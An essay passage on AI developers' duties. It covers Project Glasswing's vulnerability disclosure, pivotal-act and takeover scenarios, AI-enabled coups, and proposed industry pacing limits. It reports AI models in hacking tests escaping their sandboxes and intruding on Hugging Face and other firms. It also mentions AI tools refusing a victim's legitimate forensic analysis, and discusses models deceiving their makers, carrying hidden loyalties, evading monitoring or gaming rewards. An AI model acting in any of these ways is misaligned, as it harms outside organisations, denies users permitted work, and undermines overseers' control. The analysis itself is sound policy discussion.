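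A global fund is possible in principle. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a proposal for a public body that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone in the world dividends and a vote. Buying enough shares to matter would be extremely expensive, and company boards have legal ways to stop an outsider from acquiring a large stake. The United States could overcome both obstacles by law, but it would then give foreigners half of its most valuable companies.

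There are also reasonable arguments for beginning with a national fund. Unlike the Windfall Trust, it would be backed by courts and elections. Another argument is Nagel's view that fellow citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners.

How soon a government collects the money also affects foreigners. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who study taxation after AI has replaced most human work, compare taxing self-directed AI systems to harvesting, because taking less now leaves more to grow. The right rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future. A country could reasonably keep its fund small at first, but if it waited until the fund was enormous to decide foreigners' share, its citizens would have much more to give up.

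Congress could avoid this by reserving a small percentage for people abroad from the start. If it set aside 1% of Sanders's dividend, each American would lose about $10 a year, and the 650 million people who go hungry would get about $5 each, which would hardly help them. But if the fund grew a hundredfold, the same 1% would give each hungry person almost $540 a year, and Americans would still receive more than $100,000 each.

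## Project Glasswing and the duty to repair before others attack

Windfall clauses and wealth funds would share out money that AI may earn years from now. A developer whose model can find ways into other people's computers may have to act much sooner, because other developers may soon have models that can do the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model with unusual hacking ability. The company kept the model from the public and let chosen organisations use it to repair their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

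Anthropic was far from having decisive control, since governments could regulate it and it expected rivals to catch up within a year. But for a time it knew about weaknesses in software that billions of people relied on, and those people had no say in how it used that knowledge.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

All complex software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an intruder steal data or shut a system down. Many go unnoticed for years because few people have the skill to find them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

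Anthropic could have released the model, but that would have given it to attackers and defenders at the same time. It could also have withheld the model from everyone, but it expected other developers to build similar ones soon, and some of them might take fewer precautions. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, puts the interval at 6 to 12 months. Anthropic lent the model to defenders, hoping they would fix the worst flaws before then.

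The plan makes sense only if defenders can both find and fix flaws before the next developer's model arrives.

### Who got access

The first partners were the large cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Linux operating system. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

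All eleven named partners are American, but people everywhere use their software, so a repair to Windows or Linux can protect a clinic in Malawi as well as a bank in New York. Helping these partners was also in Anthropic's commercial interest, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to its models.

In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements, presumably because a careless member could let outsiders use the model. On 6 October Anthropic opened a broader programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into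 one of them. Security teams can apply for access.

### Why finding outran fixing

Within weeks, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic separately searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed its first public figures on to a security mailing list. By 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, and it knew of patches for 97. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, noted that "disclosed" meant only that Anthropic had told the people who maintain the software. Anthropic (2026) has since published figures for 2 November, which include flaws that other Claude models found:

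| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities with a known patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12% between May and November. In May, Anthropic could fairly attribute the low share to timing, since most maintainers were still within the 90 days that researchers normally allow before they publish a flaw. The 90-day period no longer explains the November figures. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports still had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the reports were probably mistaken, though, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

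A model can search for flaws day and night, but people do most of the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how dangerous it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. A maintainer then has to design and release a patch, and users have to install it. Anthropic had six security firms check its findings, and by November they had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Many maintainers were already struggling with worthless AI-written reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

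Businesses that repaired their own code were much faster. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, which then ran on Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

Security researchers usually consider their job done once they have reported a flaw privately to the maintainer and allowed a reasonable time for a fix. That convention suits a person who finds a few flaws a year and reports them to a company with paid staff. If Anthropic followed it for thousands of flaws, it could count its duty as done even if maintainers had no time to read the reports. The convention could even leave people worse off if the deadline passed and the details became public before the flaw was fixed.

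If the duty is to remove a danger, it should last until a working patch exists and users have had a fair chance to install it. Anthropic cannot force a volunteer maintainer to accept a patch, and it would be worrying if it could, but it can check its findings, write and test patches, and pay people to help. If each of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch took one engineer two weeks, the work would take about 170 engineer-years and cost about $34 million at $200,000 a year per engineer.

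Anthropic offered almost exactly that amount for open-source security in August, when it announced a $35 million fund in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). But the fund consists of Claude usage credits, which cannot pay an engineer's salary. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) pointed out that credits help projects that already have people to use them.

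In June Anthropic had promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting patches to users. But in October it launched another service for finding flaws. OSS Scanner is free and sends maintainers findings that no human has checked, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Maintainers have to ask for it, and unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline, so the arrangement is fair to teams with time to spare. Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with serious reports, so it does not help a lone volunteer who has fallen behind.

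### How serious the flaws were

By 22 May, reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. By November, they had confirmed 94.2% of everything they had reviewed. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer does not think it worth fixing, so the share of findings that made anyone safer is lower.

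*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own work, but the outside reviewers' lower ratings in May also suggest that Claude overstates their severity.

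Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In November OSS Scanner sent his team 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, and the scanner had rated all but one of them as low severity. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, was more impressed. Help Net Security quotes his view that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

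In a later piece for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counted 442 published vulnerabilities that he could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year, and found that attackers had used only two. This is evidence that not all of them were emergencies. It is weaker evidence against the programme, since Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers notice.

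He also found that Anthropic's detailed public list marked 217 flaws as fixed, while its dashboard gave 629. Since September, maintainers had fixed 15 more flaws according to the list and 208 more according to the dashboard. Unless Anthropic explains the difference, outsiders cannot tell how fast the repairs are going.

### How large the head start was

Keeping Mythos Preview from the public protected people only to the extent that the model was better than the tools attackers already had. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 previously unknown serious flaws in open-source software. Anthropic released that model to the public the same day. Garrity later found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so others were finding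 some of the same flaws.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers objected that he could not know this without the data he was accusing Anthropic of withholding. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* reports that Stenberg had reached a view similar to Schneier's in May, after the model found a single low-severity flaw in curl. But curl is an unusually hard test, because specialists and automated tools had been searching its code for years.

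Other results favour Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but thinks they are worse than its restricted model at finding the subtlest ones and at turning flaws into attacks. If so, Anthropic's head start was mainly in attacking. That is a good reason to restrict the model, but not to treat repair as Anthropic's job alone, since any developer with a good public model could have searched for many of the same flaws and shared the work.

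### Capacity to help or contribution to the danger

Anthropic presents Glasswing mainly as help it is able to give, because it has a tool that can find flaws before criminals do. The danger it describes comes mostly from other developers, who might release similar models without safeguards. But Anthropic's own work adds to the danger, because someone could steal the model or the company's records of thousands of unfixed flaws.

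Anthropic can reply that others would have built such a model within a year anyway. This reduces its contribution to the danger but doesn't remove it. A man who pushes a child into a pond is not excused because another man was about to do the same. A stronger reply is that somebody had to be first, and people were safer with a developer that warned them than with one that did not. If that is right, Anthropic may have lowered the total danger, though it is not an impartial judge of this.

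Who should pay depends on why the duty exists. A duty based on capacity mainly requires help that burdens the helper little compared with the good it does, and the helper may charge an affordable price. Anthropic planned to charge partners once their credits ran out, at $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) the model processed as input and $125 for each million it generated. Charging is acceptable if Anthropic is only a skilled helper. If it also helped create the danger, it is more like a factory that pollutes a river and then sells bottled water to the villages downstream. It would then owe protection to the people it endangered, even if providing it was expensive.

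Anthropic's preference for organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people fits a duty based on capacity, which favours repairs that protect the most people for the money. A duty based on contribution is owed to everyone whom the model puts at greater risk, including the patients of a clinic that serves 5,000. This duty also depends on who else is responsible. Microsoft wrote its own software and profits from it, so it should pay for most of the repairs. Volunteers who give their software away have also made mistakes, but they are less responsible because nobody paid them to prevent those mistakes.

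The duties may also end at different times. If another developer released a similar model without safeguards, people would need more help, but more companies could provide it, so Anthropic's share of a duty based on capacity might shrink. Anthropic would keep its duty as a contributor, because it would still be responsible for the flaws it had found and left unrepaired. The other developer would be responsible for attacks that its own model made possible.

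Capacity and contribution both give Anthropic a duty to repair. Capacity is the better guide to what it should repair first, because where a repair will do the most good does not depend on who is to blame. Now that the work has become slow and expensive, Anthropic's contribution to the problem is the better reason to continue.

### When models broke into real organisations

In 2026 AI models also directly harmed outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability that should have stayed inside sealed computer systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then investigated the break-in with Hugging Face and admitted the company to a programme that gives approved defenders access to OpenAI's models, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

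Jacobs (2026) reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI for complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build security tools. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request at the time. The computing power would have helped the whole field, so it went beyond repairing the damage to Hugging Face. The records were closer to ordinary repair, because a victim needs to know what an intruder did.

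OpenAI also published a timeline of the break-in. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that OpenAI staff had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. The company accepted that it could have responded sooner to early signals. This adds some blame to OpenAI's causal responsibility and strengthens Hugging Face's claim.

After OpenAI's first admission, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the most serious case, the models had accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. By 30 July Anthropic was working on repairs with two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them, and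 was still trying to reach the third. By September it had found a fourth incident, notified everyone affected and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

Another company had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic nevertheless said it would approach the fixes as though the responsibility were its own. That is the right attitude towards the victims, who should not have to wait while the two companies decide who was at fault. But Anthropic did not mention compensation in its July account, although an organisation that has to check its systems and replace its passwords loses time and money.

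In these cases the duty is easy to define. Anthropic owes it to the organisations that its models entered, and it ends when those organisations are back where they would have been if the models had not entered. The duty holds even if Anthropic could do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

### Who was left exposed

A health ministry in a poor country could complain that Glasswing protected the rich first. Repairs to widely used software do reach poor countries. Anthropic's published findings include, for example, a serious flaw in DHIS2, free software that many African and Asian health ministries use to manage their data. But Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source software, whose code is not public, only where Anthropic has permission to examine it. If the ministry had commissioned its own payroll system, nobody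 would check it unless the ministry got access itself or could pay for a scan.

Even Europe's access to Mythos took a standoff to arrange, according to TNW, and poor countries have less to bargain with. As with Covid vaccines, late help may arrive after the harm. Small maintainers complain that the help creates work for them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Garrity objected that the burden of checking reports was shifting onto the people Glasswing had promised to help.

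The main reply is that wider access would also arm attackers. In April the security specialist Jeff Williams already thought it "highly questionable" that Anthropic could limit malicious uses of the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or letting someone else do so. The yearly chance of at least one failure is then about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200, and nearly 100% with 10,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced tools. States that shared civilian nuclear technology faced a similar problem, since each new recipient was another possible source of weapons.

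Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not distinguish its investigation from an attack. It had to use GLM 5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Attackers can download such models too, so restricting the leading American models may delay defenders more than attackers.

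In August Anthropic partly solved this problem by letting business customers scan their own code with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic also began building the model into other companies' security products in the same way. This makes misuse much harder, so Anthropic could safely offer the service to far more people. But customers have to pay for the scans, and they need staff who can review and install the patches. The danger of arming attackers justifies withholding the model itself from a poor health ministry, but not leaving the ministry without the money and technicians to make repairs.

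Someone also has to decide whose software comes first. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might eventually be best placed to run this work. Under the October arrangements, security teams still apply to Anthropic. If an independent body were in charge, a ministry that Anthropic had turned down could apply there.

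## Plans for a leading developer to make the rest of the world safe

Repairing software protects people from only one kind of danger. Many AI researchers worry that a system far more capable than people could pursue aims its makers never intended and escape their control. If one developer learned to build such systems safely and others had not, the others would still endanger everyone. On one view, the leader would have a duty to stop them from causing a catastrophe. This is the most ambitious form of stabilisation proposed, and it may require a developer to gain a great deal of power over other people to help them.

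### A cautious company in the lead

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, imagined a company called Magma that could within a year build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Magma would have six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy something similar. It could cause a disaster by releasing a system that turned out to have dangerous aims, or allow one by waiting so long that a less careful developer released such a system first. Karnofsky also imagined an agency that tracks AI projects around the world, which could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty organisation.

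He divided the story into three phases. In the first, nobody has AI that is both very powerful and safe, so Magma works on safety and on preventing theft. The second begins when Magma has such AI but others might still release dangerous systems, so Magma uses its AI to protect everyone else. In the third, the danger of uncontrolled AI is low everywhere, and the main worry is people misusing AI that does what they want. A duty to make others safe would be strongest in the second phase.

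Karnofsky assumed that Magma and the agency were well-meaning and trusted each other. He also assumed that the same governments would go on ruling the same people, so Magma would not try to improve how the world was run. But if several actors seemed able to seize permanent control of the world, he allowed that Magma might help a coalition it considered beneficial to become dominant. The company would then be choosing the world's rulers, which goes well beyond keeping people safe.

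### From help to force

Karnofsky's options differ greatly in how much say they leave other people. The gentlest is for Magma to publish its safety methods and its evidence of how AI can go wrong, which anyone may ignore. Magma would have to choose carefully what to publish, because demonstrating a dangerous ability might inspire careless developers to copy it. It could share sensitive research only with developers it considered careful, but it would then be judging its own competitors.

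Most people would also welcome better defences. Magma could patch weaknesses in software, as Anthropic has through Project Glasswing, or spread safe AI so widely that a rogue system would struggle to make money or find allies. If competitors consented, it could also make deals with them to slow down together, monitor each other's projects or even merge, which is a broader version of OpenAI's old promise to assist a rival.

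If Magma sells its best products only to countries that let the agency inspect their AI projects, it is doubtful that those countries freely consent to inspection. A country could easily refuse if the products were luxuries, but it would have no real choice if its hospitals and power stations could not withstand attacks without Magma's AI.

In the most extreme cases, governments might monitor foreign projects without permission, as the United States already does for secret nuclear programmes, and use sanctions, cyberattacks or military force to stop them. In Karnofsky's scenario, the agency would recommend such measures and governments would carry them out, while Magma could only argue for them. He also imagined that Magma might have to take a real risk with a possibly unsafe system of its own because others were about to release worse ones. He wanted a high bar for this, since developers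 are inclined to believe the world is better off if they act first.

Whether a leader needs the harsher options depends largely on how well safe systems can contain dangerous ones. If they can do it reliably, the leader can rely on measures that people accept. But a dangerous system might do catastrophic damage even if the safe ones had several times its resources, and then the only protection would be to stop every dangerous project. Nobody yet knows which is true. A leader should therefore have to show that the gentler measures have failed, or that there is no time to try them, before anyone uses force on its advice.

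### One decisive act

Some people doubt that help and persuasion could be enough. They hope instead for a "pivotal act", a single step taken with powerful AI that ends the danger. In the most controversial version, the first team with safe AI forcibly shuts down all the others. The reasoning resembles Bertrand Russell's case for using the American atomic monopoly while it lasted.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out and rejects the argument that the first team to build AGI should use it to destroy other teams' hardware. The argument's premises are that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values, and that if the first team builds it safely but lets others continue, one of them will probably build it unsafely. Critch accepts both premises, except that he thinks the world, not the team, would be letting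 the others continue. He denies that the conclusion follows, because well before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems that it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help to regulate everyone.

Critch also thinks merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A company that expects to fight the rest of the world will find it hard to cooperate with other organisations, and its own staff may come to distrust each other. Competitors will learn of the plan when people change jobs, and will take bigger risks to finish first because they are afraid. If the company does get powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can interfere, even though the AI might be deceiving its makers. Critch wants humanity to be able to disable the hardware of an out-of-control AI, but he does not want AI developers to be the ones preparing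 to do it.

Readers replied that supporters of a pivotal act have considered outside help but have lost hope of getting it. One commented that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Events in 2026 support both sides a little. In September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, but within 72 hours President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". A frightening incident had helped persuade competitors, as Critch would hope, but it had not persuaded the government, which could have required all of them to slow down.

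In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many acts by many people and institutions could achieve what others expect from a single act. He accepts that this takes more coordination but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

### Why rivals would not wait

A leader that wanted to use overwhelming strength to make everyone safe would first have to gain that strength, and other states might not let it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect those states to disable any project that seemed likely to give one state a monopoly on power. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly sabotage the new system's training, then launch open cyberattacks on the data centres, and finally bomb them. A state could try to protect its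 data centres by building them underground, but this would take three to five times as long and give rivals more time to interfere.

Good intentions would not protect the leader either. Its rivals would be in danger if it lost control of its AI and at its mercy if it didn't, and a promise to share the benefits would remove neither fear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting rivals inspect each other's projects, so that they can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services, and perhaps giving them a shared off-switch. But their deterrent is also dangerous, because a state that misjudged what its rival was building might start a war.

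Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for such a lead is self-defeating. A state has a reason to race only if it thinks superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and if that is true, every danger of the race is greater. Rivals have a stronger reason to attack before anyone wins. A system that can overpower every army would also cause a catastrophe if it escaped the state's control. Even if the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overpower their own country's institutions.

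They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. In their example, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by holding back if the other does too. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will.

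That result depends heavily on the prize for winning alone. If the prize were worth 9 points instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure of the other's restraint. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected the other to do. Some leaders seem to value winning that highly. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

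Katzke and Futerman give another example of how far national interest can depart from a duty to everyone. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead. A government that fears Chinese dominance as much as extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if China were just as likely to keep control of its system, waiting would cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 2%. The rest of the 20% is an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, which many people would dread but probably survive. On these numbers, waiting is the better choice if the duty is to keep humanity safe.

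Anthropic justifies competing at the frontier partly by the hope that its good practices will spread through the industry. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that competing there also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits.

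### Protected but not free

If a leader got far enough ahead anyway, ended the danger and treated everyone well, people could still complain that they were not free. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in that party's choices as it pleases, without having to answer to that party, even if it never interferes. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes, but only while the master allows it, so he has reason to keep the master in a good mood.

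A company that could shut down any computer in the world would be in the master's position, even if it only ever shut down rogue AI. Pettit accepts some interference. A tax inspector, for example, does not dominate citizens if she acts under a law they can contest and change. Similarly, inspectors could enter data centres and close dangerous ones without dominating anybody, as long as the people affected had real control over the rules. On Pettit's view, a leader that answers to nobody threatens freedom more than strict inspectors whom people can overrule, even if the leader never interferes.

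The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer disagree. They think freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so people under a reliably kind power could be almost completely free. Even if they are right, people would need some reason to believe the power was reliable. A company's leaders can change their minds or retire, and the people they protect would have no say in who replaced them.

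Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense, because enough of your neighbours could always band together and dominate you. His objection is a good reason to treat domination as a matter of degree, since many neighbours would first have to agree on a plan, while a holder of decisive control could act alone. Katzke and Futerman fear that no effective limit on such a holder may be possible, in which case the best remaining outcome would be "enlightened despotism".

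### Emergencies that do not end

Defenders of strong action can fairly reply that nobody asks a stranger's permission before pulling him out of the way of a lorry. If a catastrophe is hours away, the leading developer may have no time to consult anyone, and the catastrophe would also end the freedom of the people it killed. This argument could justify stopping a dangerous system that was about to escape, but keeping the power to stop every future system is much harder to justify.

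In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator to deal with a particular crisis, normally on the Senate's advice. The dictator had to step down within six months, and he did not decide for himself whether there was an emergency or how long it would last. Sulla and later Julius Caesar held the office without a fixed time limit, and the Republic ended soon after Caesar's death.

The danger from AI has no obvious end. People will not forget how to build a dangerous system, and the chips they need will probably get cheaper, so a leader could sincerely believe that the emergency would last forever. Karnofsky's third phase is supposed to mark the end, but if Magma decided whether that phase had begun, it would have a strong incentive to conclude that it had not.

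However, the argument from emergency weakens as the leader succeeds. A leader that can detect and stop every dangerous project has gained time, and lack of time was its reason for acting alone. It can use that time to set up a body that other people help to run, and hand the work over to it. An emergency can therefore justify sole control for as long as the handover takes, provided the leader starts at once and somebody else can judge whether it is making progress. The law of occupation likewise treats an army's control of territory as temporary.

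### Whether the main duty is to share control

Sharing control may be a leading developer's most important positive duty, because if people cannot correct the developer, everything else it gives them depends on its goodwill.

The leading developer's fellow citizens may be most immediately at risk. People trying to seize a country have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make those people unnecessary. A president might replace them with AI systems that obey only him. An insider at an AI company might secretly train its models to be loyal to her, or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers build systems that refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and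 avoid giving a few people exclusive access to the strongest AI abilities.

Katzke and Futerman similarly compare a superintelligent system to soldiers who refuse illegal orders, and think it would need moral or constitutional principles that overrode its operators' instructions. Anthropic has tried something like this with current models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so it could train a version without that rule. The public can rely on the rule only if someone outside the company can check which version is running.

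There is a serious case for having fewer controllers. A single careful holder of a dangerous system looks much safer than several. As with access to Project Glasswing, each new holder adds to the risk of misuse or theft and might also lose control of the system.

But a leader can share control of an AI system without handing out copies of it. Suppose three parties jointly control one system, and at least two must agree to any dangerous use. If each has a 1% chance per year of wanting to do something disastrous, the chance that at least two of them do so in the same year is about 0.03%. That assumes the chances are independent, which may not be true of allies with the same fears and the same AI advisers. Joint control would also be slower in a crisis, and the parties might block each other when they needed to act. Still, it reduces the risk of tyranny without letting any one party cause a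 catastrophe alone.

If Magma deleted its AI systems, the next developer would take the lead and might be less careful. Magma would do more good by keeping the systems under guard and giving others, including its staff, its government and foreigners, a binding say in what it does with them.

### The limits that developers proposed in late 2026

Developers could avoid much of this problem if none of them got far ahead. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps towards slowing down together (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Each developer would first give outside evaluators a permanent place in the company and employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try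 to coordinate with others, including China. Amodei thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring such limits using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it was not trained on. To calculate the log-perplexity, researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next, then reverse the sign. A lower figure means better predictions.

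OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 50%, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI better. Developers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, and he gives a successor to that method as an example of a milestone.

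Altman and Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also complained that OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers were being equally careful. This is an example of the trust dilemma, which a shared measure would help to solve.

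The proposal lacks the details needed to make it binding. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, so other developers cannot run the same test unless OpenAI shares that code or they all agree on another text.

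Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he pointed out that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for doing tasks well, and this can make it far more capable while its perplexity hardly changes. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, alongside their scores on a general capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

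| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that it might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways. Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses advances of this kind, and had proposed using it with other measurements. They therefore disagree mainly about how much weight to give it.

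Kaplan would rather combine several checks. Developers would test finished models, including for their ability to evade monitoring, and track how much AI was speeding up their research. They would also let in outside auditors and wait before using a new model to build its successor.

Anthropic has begun to do the last of these. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. He also wanted Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt from the 14-day wait as safety research. These complaints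 are fair, and evaluators inside the company could address them much better than another promise could.

States would find it harder to check on each other. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground ones. From outside, a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Counting computing power may not be enough either. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California's 2025 AI safety law uses to identify frontier models.

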